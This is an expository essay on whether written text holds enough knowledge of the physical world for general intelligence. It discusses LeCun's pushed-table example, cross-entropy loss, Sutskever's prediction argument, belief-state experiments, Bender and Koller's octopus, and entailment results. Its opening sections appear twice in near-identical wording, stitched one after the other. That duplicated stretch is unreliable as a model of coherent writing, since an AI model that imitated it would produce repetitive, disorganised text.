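# Whether written text contains enough knowledge of the physical world for general intelligence

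## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Systems built on these models answer questions, write programs and prove theorems, but researchers disagree about how capable they can become by learning from text alone. Critics argue that people never write down most of what they know about the physical world, so a system that learns only from text will always fall short of human intelligence. Defenders reply that text reflects the world its writers live in, and that a network must learn much about that world to predict text well. The best-known critic is Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning.

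In January 2022, LeCun, then also chief AI scientist at Meta, gave his much-discussed example in *Yann LeCun*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, any listener knows the object will move too. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," LeCun said, and he added that even a "GPT 5000", some distant successor to OpenAI's GPT models, would never learn it. He argued that text contains a tiny amount of information about the world compared with what an intelligent system needs. He called trying to get common sense from text basically hopeless and likened it to Cyc, a decades-long project to write down everyday facts by hand.

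His doubts are about the training material. In the same interview he called learning by prediction the best chance anyone has of achieving intelligence. He refused to argue with people who dismiss it as "just statistics", because he thought intelligence may well be a particular kind of statistics. He also said, without qualification, that machines could match people in every domain. He wanted them to learn by predicting video, and thought YouTube probably has enough raw data, if suitably selected, to teach a machine what a cat knows.

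### How a language model learns

Engineers begin with a very large collection of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a run of tokens and gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The training program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and becomes large when *p* is near 0. The program adjusts the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers, 175 billion of them in OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020) to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. In the 2022 interview, LeCun described an older variant, in which the program removes about a tenth of the words from a passage and the network fills the gaps. The difference between the two methods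 matters little for the question of what text contains.

LeCun's example sentence, "the ___ is chasing the ___ in the savannah", shows why people expect predicting words to teach a network about the world. The hunter could be a lion or a cheetah, the prey a zebra or a gazelle, and lions go after bigger animals than cheetahs do. LeCun used the example to criticize the gap-filling models of the time for guessing each blank independently. A model that reads from left to right has already seen "lion" when it reaches the prey, and it gets a lower penalty if its parameters reflect the link between lions and large prey, so it can learn that link without being taught it explicitly. Defenders of text think much physical knowledge leaves traces like this, but LeCun thinks the knowledge in the pushed-table example does not.

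A text-only model is one whose training data contain no images, sound, video or robot data. A multimodal model is also trained on some of these. Grounding means connecting words to the things they refer to through perception or action. For example, a child who has picked up cups has grounded the word "cup". By this definition, a text-only model has not grounded any words.

"World model" needs more care, because people use it in a strict and a loose sense. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun gives the strict one. A world model takes the state of the world at time *t* and an imagined action, and predicts the state at time *t* + 1:

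*s*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*s*(*t*), *a*(*t*))

A system with such a function can plan by searching for a series of actions that ends in a goal state. LeCun's example from 2022 is a learner driver beside a cliff, who knows without trying it that turning the wheel the wrong way will send the car over the edge. Researchers who study language models often use "world model" in a weaker sense, to mean an internal representation of a situation from which the system can predict what comes next, whether or not the system itself acts. A network might have a world model in this weaker sense and still be useless for planning.

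Correct answers do not establish that a model has either. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) gives the example of BERT, an early Google language model that scored close to human level on a test of reasoning about arguments. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" in the answer options gave away the right choice. When they rewrote the test to remove this clue, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing. One response is to look inside the network with a probe. The researcher feeds the model many sentences, records its internal activations, and trains a small classifier to identify a chosen fact from them, such as where an object in a story now is. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry that information. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to alter the activations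 and see how the output changes.

### Four claims that often travel together

LeCun's minute on the podcast, and much of the argument since, runs together claims that can be true or false separately:

- The absence claim: some ordinary physical facts appear in no text.
- The quantity claim: text as a whole holds too little data about the world.
- The inexpressibility claim: some knowledge cannot be put into words at all.
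- The necessity claim: general intelligence requires what text leaves out.

The conclusion that a text-only system can never be generally intelligent follows only if the necessity claim and at least one of the others are true. A person can accept that nobody learns to swim from a book and still reject the conclusion.

The absence claim can be read narrowly, to mean that no sentence states the fact, or widely, to mean that nothing in all of text would let a reader work it out. Only the wide reading supports "never gonna learn". The narrow reading is already doubtful for the table. Mechanics textbooks discuss a block resting on an accelerating cart, and show that friction carries the block along as long as the cart's acceleration stays below μ*g*, where μ is the coefficient of static friction and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. An object on a table that accelerates faster than that slides,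 and the textbooks cover this exception too. LeCun presumably meant that nobody bothers to spell out the everyday case. A search of training texts can test the narrow reading. For the wide one, the useful evidence is how text-only models do on physical questions whose answers such a search fails to find. The table question itself has become a poor test because the published transcript explains the answer. Later models do answer it correctly, but new variants of the question provide better evidence.

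LeCun supports the quantity claim with a calculation that a four-year-old has taken in about as many bytes through sight as the largest text collections contain. Byte counts are relevant to the claim only when combined with estimates of how much of each stream is repetition and how much a learner could use. Learning curves would be more direct evidence. If a model's mistakes about physical situations keep decreasing as its training text grows, it has not yet reached the limit of what it can learn about them from text. If those mistakes level off early while other mistakes keep decreasing, LeCun's case is stronger.

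A critic who claims that some knowledge cannot be put into words must meet a higher standard of proof, by showing that no wording would do. The table example cannot support this claim, because LeCun put the fact into words in a few seconds. Bodily skills and sensations are better candidates. Mitchell and Krakauer argue that people understand the word "tickle" because they have bodies and can link it to a sensation, while a language model can only link it to other words. A model can learn from text that tickling makes people laugh and squirm, and who tends to tickle whom, but it lacks the feeling. Researchers can investigate whether such a gap limits ability by studying experts who perform skills they cannot describe, people blind from birth who talk about colour, and robots that take their plans from language models.

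The necessity claim is the hardest to test, partly because "general intelligence" has no settled meaning. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun says that human intelligence is "not general at all" because it is a specialised product of evolution. He adds that people who speak of artificial general intelligence mean human-level AI. If human level includes everything a plumber or a nurse does with their hands, some of the physical knowledge missing from text is necessary by definition. If it means work such as research, law and programming, the claim is a prediction that would be refuted if machines without that knowledge did the work.

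One of LeCun's arguments that general intelligence requires knowledge of the physical world does not depend on definitions. He told Fridman that whatever separates people from other animals appeared within the last million years or so and involves less than 1% of the genome. He concludes that language and logical reasoning cannot be the complicated part of intelligence, and that most of the complicated part already exists in cats and dogs, which have a working grasp of physics but no words. I think this is a fair reason to expect that an attempt to copy how human intelligence developed would begin with perception.

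## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Systems built on such models answer questions, write programs and prove theorems, but researchers disagree about how capable they can become by learning from text alone. Critics hold that most of what people know about the physical world is never written down, so a system that learns only from text will always fall short of human intelligence. Defenders reply that texts contain indirect evidence about the world their writers live in, and that a network has to learn much about that world to predict text well. The best-known critic is Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning.

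LeCun, then also chief AI scientist at Meta, gave his much-discussed example in January 2022, in *Yann LeCun*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table. Any listener knows that the object will move too. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," LeCun said, and even a "GPT 5000", a distant successor to OpenAI's GPT models, would never learn it. He argued more generally that text contains a tiny amount of information about the world compared with what an intelligent system needs. He compared trying to get common sense from text to Cyc, a decades-long project to write down everyday facts by hand, and called it basically hopeless.

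His doubts concern the training material. In the same interview he called learning by prediction the best chance anyone has of achieving intelligence, and he declined to argue with people who dismiss it as "just statistics", because he thought intelligence may well be a particular kind of statistics. He also said without qualification that machines could match people in every domain. He wanted machines to learn by predicting video, and thought YouTube probably holds enough raw data, with some selection, to teach a machine what a cat knows.

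### How a language model learns

To train a language model, engineers first split a very large collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a run of tokens and gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The training program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows as *p* falls. The program adjusts the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers, 175 billion of them in OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020) to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. In the 2022 interview LeCun described an older variant, in which the program removes about a tenth of the words from a passage and the network fills the gaps, but the difference hardly matters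 for the question of what text contains.

An example from LeCun shows why some people expect predicting words to teach a network about the world. In the sentence "the ___ is chasing the ___ in the savannah", the hunter could be a lion or a cheetah and the prey a zebra or a gazelle, but lions hunt bigger animals than cheetahs do. LeCun used the example to criticize the gap-filling models of the time, which guessed each blank independently. A model that reads from left to right has already seen "lion" when it reaches the prey, so its penalty is lower if its parameters reflect the link between lions and large prey. Defenders of text think a great deal of physical knowledge leaves similar traces in writing, but LeCun thinks knowledge of what happens when someone pushes a table leaves none.

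A text-only model is trained on text, with no images, sound, video or robot data. A multimodal model is also trained on images, sound or video. Grounding is a connection between words and the things they refer to, made through perception or action. For example, a child who has picked up cups has grounded the word "cup". A text-only model has no grounding in this sense.

"World model" needs more care, because people use it both strictly and loosely. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation with the technologist James Manyika, LeCun gives the strict sense. A world model takes the state of the world at time *t* and an imagined action, and predicts the state at time *t* + 1:

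*s*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*s*(*t*), *a*(*t*))

A system with such a function can plan by searching for a series of actions that ends in a goal state. In LeCun's 2022 example, a driver beside a cliff knows without trying it that turning the wheel the wrong way will send the car over the edge. Researchers who study language models often use "world model" in a weaker sense, to mean an internal representation of a situation from which the system can predict what comes next, whether or not the prediction involves an action. A network might have a world model in this weaker sense and still be poor at planning.

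Correct answers alone do not establish that a model has either. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) describes how BERT, an early Google language model, scored close to human level on a test of reasoning about arguments. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" in the answer options helped to reveal the right choice. When they altered the test to remove this clue, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing. One response to this problem is to examine the network's internal activations with a probe. A researcher records the activations as the model processes many sentences, then trains a small classifier to predict a chosen fact from them, such as where an object in a story now is. If the classifier succeeds on sentences it was not trained on, the activations carry that information. To test whether the model uses the information,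 researchers must alter the activations and observe how the output changes.

### Four claims that often travel together

LeCun's minute on the podcast, and much of the argument since, runs together claims that can be true or false separately:

- The absence claim: some ordinary physical facts appear in no text.
- The quantity claim: text as a whole holds too little data about the world.
- The inexpressibility claim: some knowledge cannot be put into words at all.
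- The necessity claim: general intelligence requires what text leaves out.

The conclusion that a text-only system can never be generally intelligent depends on the necessity claim and at least one of the other claims. Someone can accept that nobody learns to swim from a book and still reject that conclusion.

The absence claim can be read narrowly, to mean that no sentence states the fact, or widely, to mean that a reader couldn't work it out from all of text. Only the wide reading supports LeCun's "never". The narrow reading is already doubtful for the table example. Mechanics textbooks discuss a block resting on an accelerating cart, and show that friction carries the block along unless the cart's acceleration exceeds μ*g*, in which case the block slips. Here μ is the coefficient of static friction and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. LeCun presumably meant that nobody writes down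 the everyday version. A search of training texts can test the narrow reading. How well text-only models answer physical questions whose answers such a search fails to find is useful evidence about the wide one. Later models answer the table question correctly, but it has become a poor test because the published transcript now explains the answer, so new variants of the question are better evidence.

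LeCun supports the quantity claim by calculating that a four-year-old has taken in about as many bytes by eye as the largest text collections hold. Byte counts are useful for judging the claim only with an estimate of how much of the visual input and the text is repetition and how much a learner could use. Learning curves would be more direct evidence. If a model's mistakes about physical situations keep decreasing as its training text grows, it is still learning about them from text. If those mistakes level off early while its other mistakes keep decreasing, LeCun's case gets stronger.

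A claim that knowledge is inexpressible needs stronger proof, because the critic has to show that no wording could convey it. The table example cannot support such a claim, because LeCun put the fact into words himself. Bodily skills and sensations are better candidates. Mitchell and Krakauer argue that people know what "tickle" means because they have bodies, and that understanding it links the word to a sensation rather than to another word. A model can still learn from text that tickling makes people laugh and squirm, and who tends to tickle whom. It lacks the feeling, and how much ability it loses as a result is an open question. Relevant evidence comes from studies of experts who perform skills they cannot describe, studies of people blind from birth who talk about colour, and trials of robots that take their plans from language models.

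The necessity claim is the hardest to test, partly because "general intelligence" has no settled meaning. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun says that human intelligence is "not general at all" but specialised by evolution, and that people who speak of artificial general intelligence mean human-level AI. If human level includes everything a plumber or a nurse does by hand, some of the missing knowledge is necessary by definition. If it means only work such as research, law and programming, the claim is a prediction that would be refuted if machines without that knowledge could do the work.

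LeCun also has an argument for necessity that does not depend on definitions. He told Fridman that whatever separates people from other animals appeared within the last million years and may involve less than 1% of the genome. He concludes that language and logical reasoning cannot be the complicated part of intelligence. Most of the complicated part already exists in cats and dogs, which have a working grasp of physics but no words. This is a fair reason to expect that anyone copying the human route would have to start with perception. It is a weaker reason to think no other route exists, because there was no written text to learn from while human intelligence evolved.

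### How the dispute developed

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols come to mean anything to the system that handles them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese, as a first language, from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad proposed that a basic stock of words must get its meaning from the ability to pick things out by the senses, and that description can supply the rest. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, for example, can learn what a zebra is from a sentence. LeCun's example of the pushed table raises a different problem, which is whether a system can make correct physical predictions. A model might pass LeCun's test every time, and Harnad's question would still be open.

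LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning joined the two concerns in "AI and the Limits of Language", an essay in the magazine *Noema* in August 2022. They concluded that a system trained on language alone would never come near human intelligence, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe". They attributed this limit more to language than to the machines. Language, they argued, conveys information in a compressed form and at low bandwidth, and it works between people because the listener already has a great deal of nonlinguistic understanding with which to interpret it. They added that much knowledge takes other forms, such as the drawings in wordless furniture instructions.

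In March 2023 New York University hosted a debate on whether language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding. LeCun, Browning and the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake argued that they do. The philosopher David Chalmers, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick and the psychologist Gary Lupyan took the other side. Chalmers holds that a being without any senses could in principle think, and Lupyan has since defended the power of language at greater length with colleagues. Other defenders of text include Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argued that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill answered the concern about grounding by arguing that much of a concept's meaning lies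 in its relations to other concepts, and that a network can learn those relations from text.

Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey that asked researchers in language processing whether some model trained only on text, with enough data and computing power, could understand language "in some nontrivial sense". Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed. Such understanding requires much less than general intelligence, so those who agreed were not contradicting LeCun.

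LeCun has repeated his conclusion many times, with different emphases. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a talk in Paris, much the same as one he gave in New York in April 2025, in which he said that merely scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI. In an interview clip reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家, he again focused on the data, saying that training on text can never be enough and that systems have to understand the real world. In the conversation with Manyika, he focuses more on method, objecting that language models try to predict every detail of their input, that a pure language model does not plan, and that correcting one with expert answers gets ever more expensive as the range of questions grows. These objections could all hold even if text contained every physical fact a person knows, so evidence about what text contains does not bear on them.

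### Why the newest models are awkward evidence

GPT-3 learned from text alone. Most leading models of 2026 have also learned from images, which makes their successes hard to interpret. A common technique is to cut a picture into small squares and convert each square into the same kind of list of numbers that the network uses for a word, so that one network can process both. When such a model correctly describes what happens to a cup when someone pushes the table under it, it may have learned this from text, images, or both.

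Further training also makes it harder to tell whether a model's knowledge came only from existing text. After the initial stage, developers train the model on answers written by experts. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many outputs and the training program strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones. Sometimes people give the scores, and a person who marks down an answer because it balances a cup where it would fall is passing on knowledge gained by seeing and handling objects. For programs and mathematical proofs, a computer can check the outputs, which teaches the model things that no existing text contained. Even a model that has never processed an image may have learned from captions that a multimodal model wrote.

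The clearest evidence therefore comes from text-only models with documented training data, from small networks that researchers train on artificial texts, and from comparisons between models that differ only in whether they saw images. If a text-only model solves a physical problem it could not have memorised, text was enough for that problem. Failure proves less, because a bigger network or a better training method might have extracted more from the same text. For multimodal models, failure is more informative than success. If a model has seen millions of pictures and still misjudges a simple physical situation, a shortage of pictures cannot fully explain the error. Such a failure would not surprise LeCun, who told Manyika that cutting video into squares and predicting them like words does not work that well, because nobody knows how to assign probabilities to all possible next frames the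 way a language model does for all possible next words.

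## What a perfect predictor of text would have to know

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so perfect prediction has an exact definition. That definition makes the defenders' argument from prediction precise. Some steps of the argument are theorems, while others are guesses about how real networks learn. LeCun's objection is strongest against the guesses.

### The training loss

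Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that token *x* comes next, given everything before it, and let *q*(*x*) be the probability the network gives it. The average penalty is the cross-entropy loss. With logarithms to base 2, its unit is the bit:

*H*(*p*, *q*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *q*(*x*)

Replace log₂ *q* with log₂ *p* − log₂(*p*/*q*), and the sum splits into two parts:

*H*(*p*, *q*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*) + Σ *p*(*x*) log₂(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)) = *H*(*p*) + *D*(*p* ‖ *q*)

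*H*(*p*) is the entropy of the text, which training cannot change. After "she rolled the die and got a", even a perfect predictor has an average penalty of log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Training can reduce only *D*(*p* ‖ *q*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. A perfect predictor is therefore a system whose probabilities match the true ones in every context that occurs. Its probabilities for whole texts would also be correct, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*).

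### Sutskever's argument

In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, granted to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a language model learns statistics, but argued that to compress them it has to capture what in the world creates them. People produce text because they have thoughts, feelings and ideas, so he expected a good enough predictor to work those out as well.

Any predictor of text can also be used to compress it. The compressed file uses about −log₂ *q* bits for a token to which the predictor gave probability *q*, so a lower loss means a smaller file. Sutskever expanded on this in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, which NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) dates to the day after the launch of GPT-4. According to the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he called text "a projection of the world" and said that very good compression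 must extract "all the hidden secrets" in the data. His early evidence was a network that OpenAI had trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The researchers found a single unit in the network that tracked whether a review was favourable, although nobody had labelled the reviews.

He then gave Huang the example that people usually quote, a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and many clues. The text stops on the last page, just before the detective tells everyone the criminal's name. To predict the next word, a reader has to work out who the criminal is.

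The example shows that predicting a single word, the culprit's name, can require a lot of inference, but it is less clear that training would produce that inference. With five equally likely suspects, a network that guesses has an expected loss of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, on the name, and one that has solved the case has a loss of zero. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, the difference is 0.000023 bits per token. A network could also get part of that reduction without solving the case, by learning that the culprit is rarely the first person the police suspect. The clues are all in the book, and only some of them require knowledge of the physical world, such as how long a wet footprint takes to dry.

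In a talk the following month, which Stanford eCorner (2023) published, Sutskever called prediction the way to "operationalize understanding", that is, to make a vague word measurable. He told Huang that networks trained only on text rate red as closer to orange than to blue, because visual information "slowly leaks in through text". Networks would learn such things faster from images, and he described the choice between text and images as a matter of exchange rates. A short calculation can estimate how slowly networks might learn a fact about tables from text.

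### A cup, a table and one bit

Suppose that in half of a corpus's stories a cup stands on a table, and in the other half it stands on the floor beside the table. Someone pushes the table. The story continues "and the cup", and the next token is "moved" if the cup was on the table and "stayed" if it was on the floor. A network that ignores the cup's position can do no better than give each word a probability of ½, for a loss of −log₂ ½ = 1 bit. A network that uses the position can give the right word a probability of 1, for a loss of 0 bits. The entropy at this token is zero, so the first network's loss is all divergence, and a perfect predictor has to use the cup's position relative to the table.

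Suppose that such a sentence turns up once in a billion tokens. Using the relation then lowers the average loss by a billionth of a bit per token. A model whose loss was a hundredth of a bit above the entropy, which would be extremely good, could still lack ten million distinctions as rare as this one. Nobody knows the entropy of human writing precisely, so developers cannot work out from the loss how much a model is missing.

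A network may still learn the fact. The penalty at the token itself is a full bit every time, and a training run of ten trillion tokens would include the sentence ten thousand times. More importantly, the relation of support also helps predict text about plates on a tray, suitcases on a trolley and passengers on a ferry, so a network that represents it once can reduce its loss on all of them. The physical facts a network is most likely to miss are therefore those that are both rare and unlike any others, such as an odd property of one material. Learning a fact that never affects any text doesn't reduce the loss at all. If LeCun were right that no text explains the pushed table, a network could still pick up the answer as a by-product of learning about trays and ferries, but minimizing the loss would not guarantee it.

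### Keeping track of what the text does not state

The stories above state where the cup is. More often, a reader has to infer it from hints, and a good predictor must then assign a probability to each possibility and revise it as the text goes on. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks trained only to predict the next token learn to do this. They took their theory from computational mechanics, a branch of mathematics that studies what optimal prediction requires.

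In their setting, a hidden machine moves between a few internal states and emits a token with each move. An observer sees only the tokens. The observer's belief state η is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state. For each token *x* a matrix *T*(*x*) holds the probability of emitting *x* while moving from one given state to another. After seeing *x*, an ideal observer updates as follows:

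η′ = η*T*(*x*) / (η*T*(*x*)**1**)

Multiplying by the matrix scales each hidden state's probability by how likely that state is to produce the token, and carries the result forward to the next state. Dividing by the total (**1** is a column of ones) makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One of their machines emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who joins midway and reads "01" knows that the next digit is random and the one after it is 0. An observer who reads "10" also gives 0 and 1 equal chances of coming next, but knows that if a 0 comes, a 1 must follow. The two belief states give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after, so a system that has to keep predicting must keep them distinct.

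In their main experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the output of a machine with three hidden states. An ideal observer's belief states, each a set of probabilities for the three hidden states, form an intricate fractal when plotted in a triangle. The researchers used linear regression to map 64 numbers from the network's last layer to these probabilities, and found a plane within those activations that closely reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest, but it collapsed when they shuffled which belief state went with which input.

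Another machine emitted two random digits and then a digit that depended on whether those two matched. It has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token predictions. Distances between the network's internal representations closely matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but poorly matched the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The researchers had to combine the activations of all layers to see this, because the last layer had dropped distinctions that were not needed to predict the next token.

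I think this is good evidence that training on the next token can produce more than a table of likely continuations. But these machines have only a few hidden states and can generate unlimited clean data, while a kitchen has an astronomical number of states, few of which people describe. The theory describes what an ideal predictor tracks, but we have to check separately whether each trained network comes close. Experiments with Othello moves and taxi routes test this in larger hidden worlds.

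### The octopus

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that predicting text "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", because a language model trains only on form, the marks and sounds of language. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that they defined meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intentions they serve.

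They illustrated this with a story. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never been on land, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and after a while it can predict how one of the islanders will reply. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in that islander's place. It manages small talk well. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, and it has nothing useful to send.

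Critics of the story have pointed out how little text the octopus had to learn from. It overheard one pair of islanders chatting, whereas language models are trained on survival guides, hunting stories and many accounts of bears. The octopus would have had a low loss on small talk and a high loss on emergencies, and its failure could reflect a narrow corpus rather than a limit on what can be learned from form. Bender and Koller's conclusion also depends on how they define meaning. If meaning includes what a speaker intends, then a reader of bare text never observes it directly. But philosophers also speak of the standing meaning that a sentence has for everyone, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* connects the dispute to that distinction. A system could learn a lot about what "stick" standardly means without access to anyone's intentions. Potts, Icard and colleagues, in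 *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), did not claim that such models could understand language, but knew of no definitive reason why they could not.

Another reply is that text itself contains evidence about what it means. Bender and Koller also asked whether a system could learn what programs do from source code alone, and they acknowledged that the tests programmers write are an obvious difficulty for their view. If one line sets *x* to 3 and the next asserts that *x* equals 3, a reader can learn something about what setting a variable does, because programmers mostly write assertions that hold. Readers can learn from ordinary sentences in a similar way, because people say true things more often than false ones.

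*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines whether evidence of this sort is enough. It gives an imaginary learner an oracle that answers whether any two expressions have the same value in any context, which is more information than any corpus could provide. To succeed, the learner must build representations that match if and only if the expressions' values match.

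Whether the learner succeeds depends on the language. In a strongly transparent language, an expression has the same value wherever it can occur, as "2 + 6" does in arithmetic. The learner can then go through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one that the oracle identifies as equal to the target expression, and use that string's position as the target's meaning. Two expressions get the same position exactly when they have the same value. The search always ends because it eventually reaches the target itself.

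Transparency fails once a name can stand for different things in different places. To show how serious this can be, Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages with a secret number *M*, which may be any whole number or infinity. Programs in these languages check whether some number *n* is less than *M*. If *M* is infinite, the learner asks the oracle a finite set of questions and gets the answer "less" every time. If the largest number it asked about was *N*, it would have gotten the same answers with *M* = *N* + 1. The learner therefore builds the same representation in both cases and must be wrong in one of them for numbers above *N*.

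Merrill and colleagues suspect that natural language is, if anything, harder, because words like "that" depend on a situation outside the text. I doubt the theorem tells us much about the senses, though, because it requires the learner to be right about every number, however large. Merrill and colleagues note that if *n* has an upper limit, the learner can find *M* by repeated halving with about log₂ *n* questions. Finite evidence of any kind also has the same problem. Someone who watches a machine count to a billion cannot tell by looking whether it will ever stop. A camera that could show the number itself would help, but a sentence stating the number would help just as much.

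### Reading consequences off probabilities

A year later, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) presented a positive result about entailment in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, using a more realistic picture of why people write what they write. A sentence *x* entails a sentence *y* if *y* is true in every possible world where *x* is true. For example, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has a cat".

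The argument starts with speakers who choose at random among all the sentences they believe. After such a speaker says *x*, any sentence that must be true if *x* is true is as likely to come next as a repetition of *x*, and any sentence that might be false is less likely. So *x* entails *y* exactly when *p*(*x y*) = *p*(*x x*), and we can test for entailment using a perfect predictor's probabilities.

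Nobody talks like that. The more realistic speakers in the paper follow the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation: they try to be informative and they try to be brief. For them, *x* entails *y* exactly when

*p*(*x y*) / *p*(*x* END) = *p*(*y y*) / *p*(*y* END)

where END means that the speaker stops. If *x* entails *y*, then saying *y* after *x* gives the listener no new information, and neither does saying *y* twice. In both cases only the effort of saying *y* affects how much less likely it is than silence, so the two ratios agree.

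This bears on physics because the possible worlds in the proof are the ones that speakers might believe they are in. If ordinary physics holds in all of them, then "the cup moved" is true in every world where someone gently pushed the table it was on, and the equation applies to this physical consequence as it does to any other entailment. If speakers behave as the proof assumes, the fact that they rarely add a remark is also part of the evidence that it was obvious. This counters the complaint that people leave the obvious unsaid, a tendency known as reporting bias.

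That evidence is hard to extract. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that running the test by counting sentences would take about 10¹⁰ sentences if each were four words long, roughly the amount in GPT-3's training data. For ten-word sentences, it would take 10¹⁷, or ten million times as many. A language model might estimate the missing probabilities without counting, but the arithmetic is even worse here than in the cup example. The test depends on texts in which someone says the same thing twice in a row. These are so rare that a network can get their probabilities badly wrong with almost no effect on its loss, and training does little to correct the errors.

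In an experiment with three possible worlds, seven utterances and up to ten million texts, the method separated entailed pairs from others. A simple model that predicted each word from the previous two separated them better than raw counts did. Real writers fit the method's assumptions less well, since they repeat themselves to make sure they are understood. They also write fiction. In a cartoon, someone who runs off a cliff hangs in the air until he looks down, and a perfect predictor of cartoon scripts would have to account for this too.

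The paper ends with a more general theorem that drops the assumptions about speakers. It requires only that, for any two candidate accounts of what sentences mean, some text has a different probability under each. Any relation of meaning can then in principle be recovered from an ideal model, but the proof gives no method for doing so, and a computable method may not exist.

### When two worlds produce the same text

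The prediction argument applies only to distinctions that affect text, because a perfect predictor needs no others. If two versions of the world would lead people to write exactly the same things with the same frequencies, a predictor that treats them as one has the same loss as one that tells them apart.

Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, think learning from text has a structural weakness because many different states of the world can give rise to similar sentences. They call the recovery of the world's dynamics from text alone "fundamentally under-determined", and doubt that more data would be enough without further assumptions. They are right that a single sentence is ambiguous. "The cup is by the table" fits many arrangements. But a perfect predictor can keep a belief state over all of them and narrow it down using later sentences. A photograph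 is ambiguous too, since a small cup close to the lens can look the same as a large one further away. Ambiguity in single observations is a permanent limit only if nothing else in the data resolves it.

It seems very likely that some written text depends on what happens to the objects on a table when the table is pushed. People write about spilled drinks, sliding trays and crockery in earthquakes, and they would have written different books if objects stayed put while their supports moved. The case is weaker for what a cyclist's muscles do in the half-second before a wobble becomes a fall, though physiologists have published measurements even of this. A results table may contain numbers that no writer could have guessed, and to predict them well, a system would have to work out what the instruments would show from the description of the experiment.

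Sean Trott points out in *Language models and the ineffable* that researchers can test a text-only model only by putting a task into words and judging an answer in words. But if both can be put into words, text could in principle have taught the model to connect them, if only as a list of memorised pairs. Such tests therefore cannot measure knowledge that truly resists expression, and even a perfect score on written questions would not bear on claims about it. Trott still favours rigorous testing with altered versions of tasks, and thinks arguments about what language can teach should rest mainly on the results.

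Alaswad and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps to separate what a text contains from what a system does with it. They wrote the rules of a new game, FLUX, in ordinary language and compiled them into a simulator that tracked the exact state of play. Agents that learned by trial and error inside the simulator won about 79% of their games, against 11% for language models that worked from text, which made illegal moves and lost track of the state. Since the simulator came from the written rules, the text contained the complete dynamics of the game. But the agents had also practised in the game itself, so the gap is weak evidence of how the two would compare with equal preparation.

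### From predicting to acting

Even perfect prediction of text doesn't guarantee correct answers about situations that texts never describe. If a context has zero probability under *p*, the network can give any answer there without changing the loss. Patel asked Sutskever how a predictor of human text could ever surpass humans, and Sutskever's reply depends on such a context. He suggested asking the network what a person of great insight and capability would do, and thought that it could extrapolate even if no such person exists. It may well do so, but that depends on how networks generalise and doesn't follow from their low loss.

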